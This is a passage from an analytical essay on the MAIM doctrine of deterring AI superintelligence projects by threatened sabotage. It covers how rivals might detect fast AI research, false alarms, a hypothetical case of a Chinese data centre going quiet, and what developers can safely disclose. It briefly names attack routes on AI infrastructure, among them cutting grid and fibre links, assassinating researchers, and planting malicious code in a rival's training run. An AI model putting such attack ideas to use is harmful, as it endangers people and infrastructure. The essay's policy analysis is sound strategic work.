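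Unattributed sabotage could also be mistaken for an ordinary fault, because large training runs break down often. Meta reported about 420 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on some 16,000 chips. An attack that the target mistook for a fault would deter nobody. A nervous government might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

### Knowing in time

Estimates of how long a recursion would take vary widely. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis warns that it could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Delaney notes that a very slow recursion might never give the leader a decisive advantage, which would remove the reason for an attack. MAIM therefore fits best when a recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but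 slow enough for the rival to react.

Anthropic's case suggests that this middle range is narrow. The faster progress began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. METR would presumably have been quicker with permanent access, but even with the company's cooperation it needed 11 weeks. If a recursion took six months, a foreign agency needed two to notice it, and analysts needed two more to convince their leaders, only two months would remain for private warnings, limited sabotage and harsher measures. The proposal depends on escalating gradually, so that the other side has a chance to back down.

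### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a usable red line, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while fully automated AI research could begin without the other side knowing, and a vague threshold doesn't make it easier to detect.

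*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state would have to threaten an attack over a line it cannot monitor in order to become able to monitor it. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor those far better, but the leading states would be harder to persuade to accept this line because they would have to give up much useful AI.

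False alarms are a more serious problem. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a dash to superintelligence. A simple calculation shows why a government might attack on weak evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the suspected project is real, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss if it succeeded, and *A* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking seems worthwhile if:

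*p × s × L > A*

If leaders think the loss from a dangerous project would be 20 times the harm from attacking it, and that sabotage is certain to work, they would attack whenever they saw more than a 5% chance that a project was dangerous. Close to that threshold, about 19 out of 20 attacks would hit harmless projects. If sabotage had only a one in four chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. The proposal's first step makes attacks on harmless projects more likely, because the more firmly a government believes that superintelligence means domination, the less evidence it will require before attacking.

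Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, had warned with two colleagues of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and he repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce it through agreed steps of escalation and mutual checks. They are partly right, because intelligence agencies will watch rival laboratories and prepare cyberattacks on them whatever anyone proposes. But a public doctrine of sabotage would also give officials a ready-made plan and a reason to expect an attack from the other side, and nobody has built the checks that might prevent mistakes.

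Threats also give developers a reason to hide their work. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of hardening data centres, concealing progress and promising massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening would be expensive and would confirm a rival's hostile intentions. But hardening would be weak evidence of hostility, because companies also need strong security against criminals and thieves. Delaney says that anyone who favours MAIM might even advise American companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what they are doing.

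RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants them to improve their intelligence capabilities and make their AI infrastructure harder to destroy, partly by concealing and dispersing it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI. To a proponent of MAIM, a country that followed this advice in good faith would appear to be preparing a bid for AI dominance.

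Sabotage also seems unlikely to work. Abecassis notes that developers watch training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the well-known computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, covert sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue anyway, but say that the threat would raise its costs and steer it towards less dangerous methods.

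Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had, leaving Washington unsure whether to trust its own model. A bluff would take little effort and might delay military use more than damaging a building would. It could also encourage the United States to hide its next run more carefully.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about intelligence. MAIM's supporters show convincingly that a state would have reasons to attack and that today's data centres are vulnerable, but not that the state would know when to attack.

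### A large site goes quiet

In a hypothetical case, American analysts are watching a Chinese company whose main data centre holds 80,000 H100-equivalents. In March, vapour stops rising from the cooling towers. By June, 30 of the company's best researchers, who used to publish every few months, have published nothing since the winter. This silence is limited to one company, whereas the silence Flerov noticed in 1942 extended across a whole field.

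| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Warmer weather has made the vapour invisible | Fans still turning, heat in infrared images |
| The company is replacing chips or repairing the site | Deliveries, tenders for servers, service moved elsewhere for a while |
| It has run short of money or working chips | Unpaid suppliers, departing staff, slower service for customers |
| It is protecting commercial secrets | New products and job adverts continue |
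| Beijing has restricted publication | Researchers at other companies fall silent at about the same time |
| It has paused training for safety reasons | Staff still at work, internal messages about tests, an explanation from officials |
| A secret project has taken over the staff | Researchers move together, chips go to an unknown buyer, heat appears at another site |

More than one explanation could be true. The company might be replacing its chips just as Beijing tightens publishing rules, in which case the two signs would be unrelated.

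The analysts should first get a new infrared image, which is cheap and could show within a day whether the site is hot. If it is, they no longer have a physical clue, only the missing papers. If it is cold, nobody is training a large model there, and the alarming explanation requires a second site with enough power and chips. The analysts should then use the company's models to see whether the service has changed, and check whether other Chinese researchers are still publishing. These tests use public information and put no source at risk.

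If the answers still suggest a secret project, the agencies would need an informant or an intercepted message to learn what the researchers are working on. Papers often appear months after the work, so by June the researchers could have been working on a new project for half a year. American officials could also ask Beijing through the new alert channel, though Beijing might refuse to answer even if the explanation were innocent.

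Sabotaging the quiet site would make little sense under any of these explanations. If the company is repairing it, the attack would be a needless provocation. If the staff have moved to a secret project, the attack would miss that project and warn the people running it.

### When openness helps and when it guides an attack

Rivals could prevent some false alarms by disclosing how they use their computers. A developer could report how much of its computing power goes to serving customers, to supporting human researchers, and to research that AI carries out alone. It could also announce long shutdowns in advance, so that rivals would not be alarmed when a building went cold. These disclosures would reveal little of use to an attacker. The reports would need outside checks, and because China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust the other's evaluators, the evaluators would have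 to come from both countries or from a third.

Honest figures could still cause alarm. METR's estimate, for example, would not reassure a government that sees accelerating AI research as the danger sign. Disclosure is most likely to calm a rival when it reveals a limit, such as a rule that people must approve each new training run, or when it shows that neither side is gaining a large lead.

Other details would mainly help an attacker. They include the layout of a site's power supply, the software that controls its cooling, where a company keeps copies of its models, and the home addresses of a few essential engineers. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes damaging grid connections, cutting fibre-optic cables and assassinating researchers. Developers should also keep new training methods out of their reports, because a rival could use them to speed up its own work.

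Whether to declare the locations of large data centres is harder to decide. Declaring them would help verify treaties and tell an attacker little that satellite images do not already show. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and proposes building data centres in remote places, where a rival could destroy them without killing civilians. That would limit the harm from an attack, but it could also make leaders more willing to order one.

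Openness is safest for a country that could recover from an attack. If it kept spare equipment and backup copies of its models at several declared sites, a rival could see roughly what it had and would know that destroying one site would achieve little. Hidden sites would offer similar protection, but the rival would have to guess how many there were.
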